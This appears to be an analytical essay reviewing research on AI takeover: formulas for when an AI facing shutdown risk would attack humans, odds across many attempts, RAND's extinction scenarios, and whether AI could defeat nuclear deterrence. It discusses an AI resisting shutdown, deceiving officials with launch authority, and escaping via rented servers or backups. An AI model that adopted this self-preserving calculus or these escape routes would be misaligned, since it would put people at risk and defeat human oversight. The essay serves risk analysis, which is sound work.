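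*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that faces a fixed risk of shutdown in each period and can end that risk by confronting humans, at some cost. The model assumes that the confrontation always succeeds, so it leaves out the chance of failure, but its shutdown risk can be used to estimate *w*. Let *s* be the chance of shutdown per period, and suppose the AI values each period's reward at a fraction *γ* of the one before. Compared with running safely forever, running under human control is worth

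*w* = (1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))

With *γ* = 0.99, and ignoring the cost of the conflict, the AI's threshold for acting changes like this:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Chance of success at which the AI acts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

In this version of *w*, the AI's only alternative to attacking now is never attacking. If it could also attack later with better odds, its threshold would be higher.

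The table shows a trade-off for developers. If they replace models often, each model has less time to prepare but is more willing to gamble. These gambles may be useful to people, because most would fail. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues that developers could vary each model's structure and random starting point so that different models ended up with different goals. A weak AI then couldn't count on its successors to share its goals, so it would have reason to attempt a takeover while it still could. If it expected them to share its goals, as Karnofsky's AIs do, it could leave the attack to them.

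Some AIs might never find an attack worthwhile. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, discusses the objection that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits, and that moderate power may serve a goal as well as extreme power. An AI that already gets nearly everything it wants has a *w* close to 1 and would leave people alone even if it could probably beat them. The paper still takes the case for takeover seriously, because many goals would be easier to achieve if humans couldn't interfere.

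The rule also assumes that the AI's estimate of *p* is accurate. But the AI couldn't rehearse the whole attack, and it might be as overconfident as KataGo was. If many AIs estimate their chances with some error, the ones that attack will tend to be those that overestimated them.

### One success is enough

Suppose ten AIs each make one attempt, and each has only a 10% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

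1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

None of the ten attempts needs a good plan, and the defenders have to stop all of them. This is a strong argument for the weak claim, but it depends heavily on the attempts being independent.

An attempt's chance of success will fall if the defenders learn from earlier failures. If the first attempt has a 10% chance and each failure halves the chance of the next, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about 19%, and further attempts would add almost nothing. The ten AIs may also all use the same kind of attack. If the 10% is the chance that this kind of attack works at all, they have a 10% chance between them. But later AIs may be more capable. If each has a chance five percentage points higher than the last, rising from 10% to 55%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

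Defenders can learn from a failed attack only if they recognise what it was. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identified working out who was responsible as a key need. In July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it before OpenAI realised that the AI was one of its own.

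Even when people know about a takeover attempt, they may be unwilling to do what is needed to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, using a specialised AI to fight it, and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics. The shutdown and the nuclear explosions would also harm hospitals, banks and the defenders' own communications. An AI that kept each attempt small might reasonably bet that no government would take such measures.

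### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer had earlier led a three-person RAND team that studied whether an AI could kill everyone, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It counted only complete extinction, not the collapse of society, and didn't consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone.

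The team expected some people to survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill all but one person in two million to get the population below 4,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team concluded that it could not rule this scenario out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

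The third scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

In all three scenarios, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer concludes that an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail, though he thinks someone could plausibly build one that did, perhaps by accident.

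The study is better evidence about these three methods than about extinction in general, since an AI might combine them or use a method the team didn't consider. The Sociable quotes the report's example of a combination, in which a less lethal disease would be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

### Control without extinction

An AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take over. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The group argues that an AI would similarly need only to show enough strength and weaken its opponents' ability to resist.

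The number of deaths understates the force that made the Netherlands surrender, because Germany also had an army in the country and could bomb other cities. An AI would have to make an equally believable threat, and would have to reveal itself to do so.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. By this definition, people could lose control for a week and then regain it. A takeover is permanent, but it can leave people alive. An AI that still depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and while they did that work, it wouldn't need the last of RAND's four capabilities.

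One commenter objected that the reply moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The response was that extinction becomes much easier once an AI is in control, and the AI would then have no reason to hurry. Both points seem right. RAND answered the question it set out to study, but someone worried about takeover can accept nearly all of its findings and still be worried.

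### A safeguard built to survive a first strike

Most human safeguards would work poorly against an opponent that plans in secret and strikes without warning. Nuclear forces are an exception, because countries have designed them to withstand a surprise attack. Countries keep enough weapons hidden or protected that some would survive any attack and could be fired in return, which strategists call a second-strike capability. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once, cut off the orders to fire, or shoot down the remaining missiles.

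Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two security experts interviewed in 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, think AI would struggle to do any of this. Submarines are the hardest target. Sea water blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data to pick out patterns that people miss. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time.

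AI would be more useful against the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, because finding them mostly means sorting through images. But the defenders have cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as decoys, netting over roads or driving faster.

Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly make a difference through a cyberattack on the systems that carry orders. But an attacker can't test it on the real network without appearing to start a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Even if the cyberattack succeeded, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

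Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s, because the obstacles are mostly financial. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence isn't worth the money. It would become worthwhile if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. Cheaper satellites and underwater drones could similarly make it affordable to track submarines across whole oceans.

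His figures don't fully support this. He forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs may be optimistic. Research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. If AI made that work free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects savings on parts and manufacturing, but those costs would have to fall by about 70% to 80% for the total to fall tenfold.

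The outcome may depend on how quickly each side can react. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would mainly provide time, which China could use to build better defences with its own AI, while Russia would fall further behind. Missile defences take years to build and rivals can watch the construction, but they might see no sign that a country had suddenly got better at analysing intelligence it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI advanced from below human level to far above it within months, a rival could become vulnerable without knowing it.

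These analyses all concern one country using AI against another, and an AI acting for itself could be harder to deter. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that such an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups. Failure would then no longer be worth 0. If it is worth *f*, the AI should act when

*p* > (*w* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

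When *w* is 0.95, the AI needs a chance of success above 95% if *f* is 0, but only above 50% if *f* is 0.9.

Deterrence also requires a target. Missiles can threaten an enemy's cities, but an AI might be running on computers in dozens of countries, including the defender's own. It could also choose a plan that didn't involve the missiles, such as quietly renting servers through human allies, or one that used them. RAND considered several routes to nuclear war, including one in which an AI deceived the people with authority to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. An AI that supplied this analysis could influence how leaders used their weapons without having to find any submarines.
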